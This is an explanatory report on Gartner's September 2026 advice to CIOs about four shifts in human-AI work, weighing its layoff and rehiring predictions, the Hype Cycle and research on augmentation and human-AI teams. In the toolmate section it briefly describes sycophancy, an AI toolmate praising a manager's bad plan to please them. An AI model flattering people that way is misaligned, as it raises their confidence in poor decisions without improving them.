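# Gartner's Four Shifts Shaping the Future of Work for CIOs (September 2026)

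## What Gartner announced in September 2026

Gartner sells research and advice on technology and management to large organizations. In a press release on September 9, 2026, it told chief information officers (CIOs) to prepare for four shifts in how people work with artificial intelligence. Gartner (2026) also predicted that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because AI replaced them, often at a significantly higher cost. *30% of AI-displaced workers may need to be rehired by 2029* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) appeared in The New Indian Express on September 9. *Gartner thinks these four trends will shape the future of work* (Hale, 2026) appeared on TechRadar on September 10, which some accounts give as the date of the announcement.

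### Gartner and its clients

According to Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*, the company had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025. About $5.1 billion came from its Insights business, which sells organizations access to Gartner's written research and experts, mostly under multiyear contracts. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. About 13,300 enterprises held Insights contracts at the end of the year, down from 15,200 in 2022.

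Gartner addresses CIOs because they are its main customers. The sales division that serves heads of IT and their teams accounts for more than 75% of Gartner's contract value, and human resources, finance, legal, supply chain and other business functions make up the rest. Gartner uses software to analyze its clients' searches and questions and identify the most urgent topics, which its analysts then write about. A release about AI and jobs therefore probably gives some indication of what CIOs were asking about in 2026.

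Gartner has a commercial interest in the subject. It advises companies that buy AI, and it advises the vendors that sell it on which products to back and how to price them. Its chief executive and chief financial officer told shareholders that AI "creates a long-term growth runway" because executives will need guidance for many years. Gartner benefits if AI at work looks too promising to drop and too difficult to manage without an adviser, and the four shifts describe it that way. This is a reason to ask for evidence, but hardly a reason to dismiss the advice. Gartner says no third party influences its research, and its warning against layoffs is unlikely to please clients who have already made them.

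### The release and its argument

Gartner quotes only one analyst in the release, Tori Paulman, a vice president on the team that studies technology and talent for CIOs. According to Gartner's page on Paulman, they worked in corporate IT, including at Lucasfilm and Putnam Investments, before joining the firm in 2021. Since 2022, they have led its Digital Worker Survey, on how employees use workplace technology. They also started the *Hype Cycle for the Future of Work*, the yearly report that the release draws on. Their page dates the first edition to 2023, although Gartner called the July 2024 edition "inaugural".

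Paulman's main contention in the release is that executives will look back and see that they mistook automation for the point of AI, when "workforce amplification was the opportunity". Amplification is Gartner's term for using AI to increase what employees can do instead of replacing them.

To explain its rehiring prediction, Gartner says that layoffs may save money for a while but erode institutional knowledge (what employees know about how and why work is done) and reduce the supply of people who could grow into more senior jobs. Gartner adds that because the labor force is growing slowly or shrinking around the world, companies that later need such people will have to compete for them and pay more to recruit and train them. Paulman's alternative is a "talent remix," in which companies use AI to reshape roles and move workers from less productive tasks to new ones.

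Only then do the shifts appear, under Gartner's own headings:

1. "Expand Human Capability Through the Human-AI Relationship": as AI becomes a "toolmate", a system that works interactively alongside an employee, companies should use it to strengthen people's judgment and keep them accountable.
2. "Empower an AI-Ready Workforce That Adapts (Not Just Adopts)": organizations need employees who keep learning and can move between changing roles, and executives who understand AI.
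3. "Deepen Context, Judgment and Meaning": companies should keep human oversight and make sure that workers know why a process runs as it does, as well as how.
4. "Build a Foundation for Compound Value": each use of AI should be faster, cheaper and safer than the one before.

Gartner makes its second numerical prediction under Shift 4. It says that by 2027, competitors that reinvest their AI productivity gains in innovation, modernization and training will have "eclipsed" 75% of the organizations that prioritize taking those gains as cost savings.

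Gartner makes the rehiring prediction, by contrast, in its opening case against cutting staff and does not tie it to any of the four shifts. On October 28, Gartner (2026) used the same 30% figure in the headline of a separate release on human resources, this time saying the rehiring would follow if organizations did not overhaul their workforce planning.

### The Hype Cycle

Paulman says the 2026 *Hype Cycle for the Future of Work* shows early AI investments hitting the "Trough of Disillusionment". The phrase comes from a chart that Gartner has published since 1995 and now produces for many fields, with more than 150 versions in 2026. Each version places technologies along the same curve, which climbs steeply to a peak, falls, and then rises gently before leveling off. The curve's height shows what people expect of a technology, and the horizontal axis relates those expectations to its proven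 value over time.

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for the Future of Work, 2024* (2024) defines the five stages of the cycle. The Innovation Trigger is the breakthrough or product launch that gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, more people use the technology, but there is still more excitement than proof that it meets their needs. In the Trough of Disillusionment, enthusiasm fades and early adopters report performance problems and a low return on investment. On the Slope of Enlightenment, early adopters start to see benefits, and other organizations learn how to adapt the technology to their own circumstances. On the Plateau of Productivity, more users see the benefits and the technology becomes mainstream.

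Gartner says the passage often takes three to five years and that some technologies drop out along the way. But in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Gartner analyst Mark Raskino gave a range of 10 to 30 years, with customer relationship management software taking about 20.

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, presented the chart as a scorecard for separating hype from reality and an aid to deciding when to adopt a technology. Gartner still recommends it for timing purchases, suggesting that a company with an appetite for risk might move early, while a more moderate one would insist on a cost-benefit analysis first. Gartner also estimates how far each technology is from maturity. Crable (2025) reported in *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Future of Work 2025* that Gartner put "vibe coding", in which a developer has AI write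 software and ignores the code itself, less than two years from maturity. The September 2026 release lists vibe coding among the technologies that can support Shift 4, but its text does not place any named technology on the curve.

Gartner defines the trough by early adopters' disappointing results, so the claim does not mean that AI has stopped improving. Paulman says that the challenge facing executives "is no longer technological". 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* quotes Gartner analysts writing in June 2024 that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, had passed the peak. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, the Financial Times' *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'* described the technology as sliding into the trough. On October 1, 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that spending on AI remained strong but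 that the value companies got from it was uneven. It added that concerns about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to whether applications built on them are reliable and pay for themselves.

Gartner does not place all AI at that stage. In April 2026 it put agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, at the Peak of Inflated Expectations, according to nocode.tech's *Gartner's 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Is Out*. Paulman refers to "early AI investments", which the release does not specify.

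### Do technologies follow the curve?

Research on the Hype Cycle gives only weak grounds for expecting AI to move from the Trough of Disillusionment to the Slope of Enlightenment, though people who accept that AI is in the trough will tend to expect it.

The difficulty is partly theoretical. The curve combines a bell-shaped curve for expectations, which rise and fall, with an S-shaped curve for technical maturity, which builds slowly, speeds up and levels off. Their interaction determines how high the peak is and how long the trough lasts, but *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes that relationship as "only sketchily articulated" in the literature. Without a clearer account of it, nobody can use the model to calculate when a given technology should recover.

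Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. They compared Gartner's treatment of three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating electricity from gasified fuel) with counts of news articles and search requests. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found that researchers had still had almost no success in verifying the cycle, and attributed the cycle's standing to its popularity with corporate clients. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and reported "incongruences" with what Gartner had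 published.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which appeared in Machine Learning Times. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." The technologies on the first chart had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped remarking on it, "emergent computing" vanished from view, and speech recognition, which had looked almost ready, took decades more.

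The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies move from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide adoption. Many others become widely used without the slump. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) offers a more favorable reading, citing an analysis of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages. That analysis, by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, uses Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017 as its data. Gartner's analysts place every technology on the same curve, so some agreement with the curve is built in. The Economist's "fifth" is also a rough figure because it depends on the same placements, but the bias should favor Gartner, and The Economist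 still found the cycle to be rare.

Gartner's placements do have some basis. The company has used stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries to position technologies, The Irish Times reported. Lee Rainie, then director of technology research at the Pew Research Center, said that the cycle was "not specifically based on data" but that Gartner's judgments often matched those of other well-placed observers. His assessment seems to fit the 2026 claim. "Trough of Disillusionment" is a reasonable label for the mood among companies that bought AI early and have little to show for it, but the label is weak evidence that their returns will now recover. People took up generative AI so quickly that the usual path is an even less certain guide. The advice in the four shifts does not depend on the curve, however, because if layoffs destroy knowledge that a company needs, they do so at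 any point on it.

### What kind of statement a Gartner prediction is

Each of the two numerical predictions gives a date, a percentage and an outcome, a form Gartner uses often. Its October 1 article contains another, that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Such predictions are best read as planning assumptions, in which Gartner tells clients what to prepare for, by when, and how common it expects the outcome to be. The percentage is a share of some group, not a probability. In the rehiring prediction, Gartner expects that employers will need to rehire 30% of a certain set of laid-off employees, but it does not say how confident it is.

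Gartner's release gives no source, method, sample or range of error for the 30% or the 75%. Gartner may explain the numbers to its clients, who alone can read the full 2026 report. The notice it attaches to its research describes the contents as its analysts' opinions, not statements of fact. Some news coverage made the rehiring prediction stronger, and some made it weaker. Gibson (2026), in *A third of employees laid off due to AI*, reprinted most of the release for the South African site IT-Online and rounded 30% up in the headline, while Dhruvaraj changed Gartner's "will need to be rehired" to "may".

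The 75% prediction would be hard to check even with the full data, because Gartner does not define "eclipsed" in the release. A company could fall behind its rivals in revenue, profit or market share without falling behind in the others. "By 2027" also leaves little time for reinvested savings to change who leads a market: less than four months from September 9 if it means the start of that year, and less than sixteen if it means the end. The rehiring prediction has a later date, and researchers could in principle count the events it predicts if they and employers agreed on which layoffs AI caused.

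## Automating work or amplifying workers

Paulman contrasts amplification with automation, which means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. Paulman says executives mistook automation for the point of AI, but this doesn't rule out automating some tasks. Gartner says the most effective organizations will "resist the temptation to automate every task," and Paulman objects to companies that use AI mainly to cut costs. Paulman says these companies risk cutting too much too early, which would hurt their ability to innovate and compete in new markets as AI matures.

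Paulman expects the competitive advantage to go to companies that reshape roles around AI. This is a claim about profit as well as about how to treat workers, so evidence that amplification is better for employees would not be enough to support it without evidence that these companies also earn more.

### The economists' distinction

Economists usually say "augmentation" where Gartner says "amplification". In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguished augmentation from automation by their effect on workers. AI augments people when it lets them do things they never could before. Workers and machines are then complements, and workers keep their bargaining power because the company cannot create the value without them. AI automates when it replicates what people can already do, which makes machines better substitutes for labor and weakens workers' bargaining power. In one of his examples,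 the jet engine let each pilot carry passengers much farther, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) classified an innovation as augmentation if it improves the quality, variety or usefulness of an occupation's output, and as automation if it substitutes for the occupation's labor. They compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with census job titles, which indicate outputs, and with descriptions of the tasks workers perform, which indicate labor inputs. For example, a patent for strengthening fingernails matched the output of the occupation that includes nail technicians, while a patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers.

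Employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, Autor and colleagues used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the pattern in employment held. The harm from automation also seemed to have grown since 1980 while the benefit from augmentation had not, but they warned that their measures were too rough to settle this.

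*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague, empirically undertested" and only weakly justified by economic history. The patent study provides some of the missing testing, but it also gives some support to the charge of vagueness. A single patent could count as both automation and augmentation, and occupations highly exposed to one tended to be highly exposed to the other. The study followed occupations over decades, so it doesn't show CIOs which approach earns a company more.

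### A support team of 100

Suppose a company employs 100 people to answer routine customer queries, and an AI system takes over 40% of them. If every query takes the same time, 60 people can handle the rest. The company could cut 40 jobs, keep everyone and serve about two-thirds more customers if the AI continues to handle the same share, or move 40 people to harder cases, such as complaints that need investigation.

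The system automates work under Autor and colleagues' definition whichever option the company takes, because it substitutes for labor in answering queries. Gartner would call only the last two options amplification. Gartner's distinction between automation and amplification therefore depends partly on what managers do with the gain.

But managers do not have a free choice, because a company can serve two-thirds more customers only if it has that many more to serve. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports an argument by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that cheaper work will create more demand for it. That happened with air travel, but people contact customer support when something goes wrong, so making support cheaper is unlikely to make them contact it much more often. The harder cases must also be worth what the company pays people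 to handle them.

The figure of 40 jobs is probably too high as well. If routine queries take up only half of the team's time, handling 40% of them frees the equivalent of 20 people. In Computer Weekly's *Gartner: How CIOs can lead the talent remix*, Gartner analyst Nate Suda said that real teams in customer service, one of AI's most successful uses, see productivity gains of 14% to 34%. He said a company needs gains of 30% to 65% before it can eliminate roles, but did not explain the threshold. If his percentages refer to output per person, even a 14% gain would in principle let 88 people do the work of 100. In practice, he argued, a 10% gain for one employee often improves the whole process by only 1%, because other steps hold up the work.

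The company might also waste the gain. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* reports that teams using AI save about five hours per person per week but spend most of the saved time on tasks that add no value. A support team that did this would neither lower its costs nor improve its service.

### Gartner's four scenarios and its jobs forecast

In November 2025, Gartner (2025) told executives to plan for four ways of combining people and AI. These differ in whether people want AI to do the work or want to do it with AI, and in whether the work changes.

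| | Work stays much the same | Work is transformed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does the work** | Fewer workers do what AI cannot | Few or no workers run an AI-first business, or part of one |
| **People work with AI** | Many busy workers do more, and do it better | Many innovative workers push beyond existing knowledge |

Gartner's example of the "fewer workers" scenario is customer service, where employees take on whatever the AI could not finish. The support team that loses 40 people fits that scenario, and the team that serves more customers fits "busy workers". Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented the scenarios, said leaders must be ready to support all four. So Gartner was treating a smaller workforce as something many companies would reasonably plan for ten months before Paulman called the focus on automation executives' "greatest mistake".

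Gartner nonetheless expects AI to increase the total number of jobs. A day before it presented the scenarios, Gartner (2025) predicted that AI's effect on jobs worldwide would be neutral through 2026 and that by 2028 AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) put the date at 2028 to 2029, citing shrinking populations, moments when customers want a person they can trust, and new kinds of work "that AI cannot absorb". *AI-led job cuts don't always mean stronger ROI* (2026) reports that Gartner expects companies to automate about 6 million roles between 2023 and 2029, or 0.3% of the world's roughly 2 billion jobs, and AI to transform about 32 million roles a year.

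The forecast's weak point is its reliance on work that AI cannot do. If AI learns to do the new jobs too, the net gain could disappear, and Gartner's May release doesn't calculate how much depends on this. The forecast is also a global total. Poitevin told ITPro, in *Gartner says AI won't create a 'jobs apocalypse'*, that she expected banking, insurance, government and education to lose more jobs than they gained, so the forecast doesn't give a bank's CIO a reason to expect headcount to grow.

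### The talent remix

Gartner has changed what it means by the talent remix. In a Computer Weekly article published before Gartner's November 2025 conference in Barcelona, Suda used the term to describe how companies such as IBM and Salesforce cut staff in older or weaker lines of business to pay for a move into selling AI. He wrote that Salesforce had laid off 1,000 employees while creating 2,000 sales jobs for its AI products. He told CIOs that if their company was not moving into AI software, hardware or consulting, "this strategy is not your strategy."

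He expected most other companies to hire fewer people instead. Layoffs made because AI had increased the remaining employees' productivity were still rare, accounting for less than 1% of the more than 241,000 job events that Gartner studied from the first half of 2025. Another 17% came from the kind of repositioning that Suda described, and 79% had nothing to do with AI.

In January 2026, Gartner (2026) told chief human resources officers to lead talent remix efforts so that the size and structure of the workforce suited the company's strategy, which still allowed for a smaller workforce. By September, Gartner was recommending the remix to CIOs in general as an alternative to layoffs, although Suda had earlier told most companies that the approach was not for them. Layoffs had paid for the original version, but Gartner no longer described them as part of the approach.

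Gartner's *What AI in the Workforce Actually Means for Your Organization* explains more clearly what a CIO would do. The CIO and the human resources department list employees' skills, compare them with what the company will need, and phase out roles before they become obsolete. People in those roles retrain and move to growing parts of the business. The company can also bring in contractors and AI agents as its needs change. Suda would have the company redesign the work before it cuts any jobs, which he said often costs one to three times as much as installing the AI. He suggested that CIOs who must save money quickly use AI to improve supplier contracts and cash management.

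Gartner's hiring advice conflicts with its warning about layoffs. In November 2025, Gartner told CIOs to restrain hiring, especially for simple tasks, and to move existing staff into areas that generate revenue. But a company that stops hiring beginners reduces its supply of future senior staff, which is one of the harms Gartner attributes to layoffs. Suda acknowledged the problem and recommended AI simulators where junior employees can practice.

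*CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026) reported on a Gartner survey of 2,002 CIOs and technology executives. Only 4% had plans to redesign roles for a workforce of people and AI agents, while 58% said their companies were pressing harder for cost improvements from earlier AI investments. Organizations with such plans were 2.4 times more likely to be top performers with AI. However, only about 80 respondents had such plans, and well-managed companies may be better at both planning and AI.

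### The survey of 350 executives

Gartner's main published evidence for amplification is a survey of 350 executives from the third quarter of 2025. Their companies all had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or autonomous technologies. About 80% reported workforce reductions. The rate was nearly the same among companies with higher returns on these technologies as among those with modest gains or negative results.

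Most of the cuts were small. *AI-driven layoffs aren’t making business sense* (2026) puts the average reduction at 1% to 15%, and Poitevin told Angelo they looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". She said the companies with the best returns had invested in their employees, for example by training them to build their own AI agents and planning new career paths for those whose jobs AI would affect.

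The survey is good evidence that cutting staff does not necessarily mean a company is getting value from AI. But it does not show that layoffs lower returns. If they did, and the companies were otherwise alike, layoffs should have been more common among companies with poor returns, but Gartner found almost no difference. Two opposite effects could also have canceled out, if some companies cut jobs because their AI worked well and others did so because they were short of money and their AI had not helped.

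Gartner could have missed a real difference because only about 70 of the 350 companies had made no reductions. If the groups with high and low returns were the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight percentage points between their layoff rates. The comparison also treats a company that cut 1% of its staff the same as one that cut 15%.

The survey also does not show that amplification raises returns. Companies that earn more from AI have more money to spend on training, so the returns may have come first, or good management could produce both. The published results do not include how much more the successful companies trained their people or how executives calculated returns. A better test would compare costs, sales and service at similar support centers a few years after they installed the same AI system, with some cutting staff and others moving people to harder cases.

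The 80% figure counts companies that reported job cuts, which large companies make for many reasons. In *Forget Layoffs*, Gartner says that none of the productivity gains at the most productive AI-enabled teams led to a net reduction in headcount. Both findings can be true if companies cut jobs where AI had not yet made much difference.

### The case for replacing workers

Replacing workers can save money. Suppose the 40 support workers each cost the company $60,000 a year. Laying them off would save $2.4 million a year, before severance and any damage to service. The company pays for the AI system either way, so moving the workers to other work is the better financial choice only if that work is worth more than $2.4 million a year, or if losing them would cost enough to make up the difference.

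The savings are also more reliable. Brynjolfsson favors augmentation, but he explained why managers often prefer automation. Labor is the largest item in almost every company's budget, and cutting costs is usually easier than expanding the market. Swapping a machine into an existing task requires little reorganization, and managers can measure the result. Gartner itself says the stock market rewards companies for announcing layoffs that AI has made possible.

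Competition may force companies to automate even when they would all be better off holding back. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, so a company that automates the job saves $70. In the paper's illustration, the worker replaces 30% of the lost income and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal companies, the one that automated bears only $3.50 of that loss and the other nine bear the rest.

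Every company has the same incentive to automate, and none can protect itself by holding back alone. As a company automates more, each additional task is harder to automate, so it eventually stops. But with these proportions, companies in an industry with many competitors automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits. Retraining workers reduces the excess automation but doesn't eliminate it.

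The basic model assumes that AI does each task as well as a person and that the company loses nothing else when the person leaves. Gartner disputes this when it warns about losing institutional knowledge. If the model's assumptions hold, a CIO who follows Gartner's advice while competitors automate may be giving up profit. If AI does the work worse, or if the freed employees can do something more valuable, following the advice may be more profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI. Suda used the same company as an example of a talent remix.

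Recent surveys of companies suggest that neither approach had produced large effects by early 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no meaningful productivity gains among large US companies that adopted AI. It lists several possible reasons, including bottlenecks elsewhere in the business and delays before companies adjust their headcount. The headcount explanation is awkward for Gartner because it implies that some gains may arrive only when companies change how many people they employ.

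The best support for Paulman comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 734 US executives. It found that gains in labor productivity came mainly from innovation and from changes that increased demand, which is closer to amplification than to cutting costs. But the gains were modest. Executives credited AI with an average increase of 1.8% in 2025, according to the study's *AI Survey Appendix*. The study also found that executives perceived larger gains than their companies' figures showed, probably because revenue takes time to follow. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Gartner surveyed only very large companies, where replacement seems most likely.

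Executives expect to use AI both to automate work and to amplify workers. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years it would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from extra output and half from fewer jobs.

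## Shift 1: AI as a working partner

Gartner's first shift concerns how employees and AI work together day to day. Gartner expects the most successful companies to use AI "toolmates" to strengthen employees' judgment, creativity, leadership and decision-making while preserving accountability. As business advice, this depends on a person with AI doing better than the AI alone, since a company that cares only about results could otherwise leave the person out. It also depends on people continuing to check the AI's work, which they may do less carefully if the AI seems like a colleague.

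### What a toolmate is

Gartner's *Forget About AI Colleagues. Meet the AI Toolmates* describes a toolmate as AI that has a distinct identity, interacts with employees in both directions and works where they can see it. In a 2024 Gartner survey, 71% of workers saw interactive AI as a teammate, and half asked it questions they would not ask a person. Gartner thinks this tendency to treat software like a person helps companies get employees to use AI. But it warns that AI cannot replace people, and that calling it "digital labor" can frighten them and erode their trust.

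Gartner says successful toolmates have three pillars:

- **Design:** The toolmate handles text, voice and images, adapts to feedback and offers help without waiting for a request, for example by reviewing a document as an employee writes it. Gartner would start with uses that connect people to information, such as training new employees.
- **Identity:** The company gives the toolmate a name that describes its task, such as "workflow assistant" but not "digital colleague", and explains what it can and cannot do.
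- **Governance:** The company tracks the toolmate's identity, performance and access to systems, trains employees and carries out regular audits.

Governance is meant to control the risk that employees will depend on the toolmate too much, trust it when they shouldn't, or lose skills they no longer practice. It is also meant to control the risk of sycophancy, where the toolmate agrees with people to please them. This is a particular problem for Shift 1 because a toolmate that praises a manager's bad plan makes the manager more confident without improving the decision.

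Gartner (2025) defines AI agents as autonomous or semiautonomous software that perceives, makes decisions and acts to achieve goals. "Agent" therefore refers to how independently a system acts, while Gartner's term "toolmate" refers to how it works with people. One system can be both, as these examples from a customer-support team show.

| Term | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A person operates it | Drafts a reply when an employee asks |
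| AI agent | It pursues a goal with some independence | Checks an order and issues a refund within set limits |
| Toolmate | It has an identity and interacts with employees | Joins the team's chat as "refund assistant" and points out unusual cases |
| Digital colleague | The company gives it an employee's status | Has a job title, a manager and a place on the organization chart |

Products that resemble toolmates already exist. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) cites Notion AI and Cursor, which put agents into the programs where people write documents and code.

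Gartner has not always distinguished toolmates from colleagues. Crable reported that Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle listed "cybernetic teammates", which imitate social interaction so well that employees treat them as colleagues. By February 2026, Gartner was warning that the phrase "digital employees" fuels anxiety and unrealistic expectations, according to Mendix's *Are They Really "Digital Employees"?*. But Gartner's *The New Rules of Human-AI Collaboration and Teamwork* still refers to AI as a "teammate" and to a future workforce of people and machines.

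### Hiring a toolmate without counting it

Gartner tells companies to leave toolmates out of labor budgets and headcount, but to treat choosing one as a hiring decision. It suggests personas based on familiar workplace characters: a Bureaucrat for compliance, a Maverick for fast and innovative work, and a Trusted Partner for brainstorming.

This advice is consistent if "hiring" means only choosing carefully. A company can write down what the work requires, test several systems on real cases and still pay for the best one as software. The personas are harder to reconcile with Gartner's advice on identity, because "Maverick" sounds much more like a colleague than "workflow assistant" does.

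Leaving toolmates out of headcount can also make layoffs look better than they are. If the company uses AI to cut 40 jobs from the support team of 100, queries handled per employee rise by two-thirds and the labor budget falls, but the cost of the AI appears in another budget. Counting the AI as employees would not help, since one system might do the work of one person or of 40. The company would learn more by reporting headcount together with the AI's cost, its errors and the time people spend checking its work.

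Gartner recommends leaving AI out of the figures partly to avoid the impression that AI is replacing people. If the company is replacing people with AI, the omission only makes that harder to see.

### What happens when AI gets a job title

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check work differently when they think of AI as an employee. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organizations listed AI agents on organization or workflow charts.

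In the experiment, each manager had 20 minutes to review the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

The label made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their org charts. Those who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had, and they requested additional reviews 44% more often. They also assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight points more to the AI. One manager in Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* described an agent named Kevin and said people asked, "Why did Kevin make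 a mistake?"

The finding comes from a small part of the sample. Krass reports 813 reliable responses, so if 23% came from organizations with agents on their charts, there were only about 60 managers from those organizations per label. Chance can produce sizable differences between groups that small. These organizations also tended to be large and in technology or finance, which might explain why the label mattered more there.

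Even so, the study supports Gartner's advice on names, which takes little effort to follow. In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a tool were keen to use it, and they did not have the heightened worries about job security seen among managers whose leaders described it as an employee. According to Krass, treating AI agents as employees also did not increase adoption of the agents.

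Dunham (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that Wiles's remedy is to make a named person responsible for each agent and its mistakes. A company cannot discipline software, so if employees blame the AI, nobody bears the consequences. Gartner's release calls for accountability but does not specify who should be accountable, and Wiles's rule fills that gap.

### When people and AI do better together

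*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people working without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it.

But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when they studied mostly older kinds of AI.

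Suppose a support worker resolves 60 of 100 complaints correctly, an AI system resolves 80, and the two together resolve 75. The AI has helped the worker resolve 15 more, but the company would have resolved another five by using the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the same pattern in the 2024 analysis, where people and AI together did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. As AI improves, people will be the stronger partner in fewer tasks. A company that wants to know whether its employees improve the AI's decisions therefore has to test the AI without them.

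Results varied widely between experiments. Collaboration worked better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that dividing the work may not be what caused the improvement. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably tested models weaker than those available in late 2026. They also used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only small samples of the agents' work.

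People and AI together can sometimes outperform either alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered classroom experiment in which 69 participants ordered stock for a simulated business in a game. A standard formula recommended how much to order. The researchers varied whether a person or an AI model made the final decision and compared the results with those of the formula and the AI without a person. Higher scores mean higher profits.

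| Who decided how much to order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| AI, using the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| AI, using the formula and occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, using the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person, using the formula and the AI's recommendation | **0.534** |

People helped by catching things the AI missed. Some orders never arrived, for example, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The AI did not always notice, and participants ordered more to make up for it.

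The average could have risen without collaboration improving anyone's decisions, if weaker players copied the AI and stronger ones ignored it. To test this, Baek and colleagues compared the distribution of scores with and without collaboration. Suppose 70% of people would score below a certain mark if each used the better of their own decisions and the AI's, but only 30% score below it when they work with the AI. Then at least 40% must have gained from working together. Using this method, they estimated that at least 30% to 60% of participants gained, depending on the game. This is good evidence of real collaboration, though it comes from a classroom game rather than a company.

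The person's role also mattered. Participants who made the final decision improved on the AI's results, while those who could only offer guidance every four rounds did not. This finding fits poorly with another Gartner forecast, from April 2026, that by 2028 more than half of enterprises would stop paying for AI assistants such as copilots and prefer platforms that commit to results, with people supervising systems that act for them (Gartner, 2026). A toolmate that helps an employee decide is close to what Gartner expects those companies to stop buying. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that better models, or better ways of giving guidance, could narrow or reverse the gap.

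In an October 2026 version of their paper, Ju and Aral compared people who worked with an AI agent with people who worked with another person. They randomly assigned 2,234 participants to one of these two kinds of team and had them create ads for a think tank's report. Teams with AI made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, but their images were worse and their ads were more alike. When the researchers ran the ads on the social network X, both kinds of team performed similarly overall. The agent used DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, so its weakness with images may be out of date.

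Their results also raise doubts about Gartner's advice that toolmates should "foster relationships". Human-AI teams that concentrated on the task made better ads, while those that chatted more socially made fewer and worse ones. But in teams of two people, social conversation went with higher productivity. Ju and Aral did not control how participants talked, so those who chatted with the AI may have been less focused on the work.

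Findings about particular tools go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a trial in which 16 highly experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to how such developers would perform in late 2026.

### Coaches, avatars and digital twins

Gartner lists five technologies that can support Shift 1: toolmates, digital coaching applications, AI avatars of employees, employee digital twins and emotion AI. The release does not define them.

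Digital coaching applications give employees feedback and advice, often while they work. In earlier research that Ju and Aral cite, a system that suggested replies to customer-support workers during their conversations increased their productivity by an average of 15%, and less skilled workers gained more. But workers who follow good suggestions may be more productive without learning anything. To show that such a system coaches people, a company would have to measure how well they work without it.

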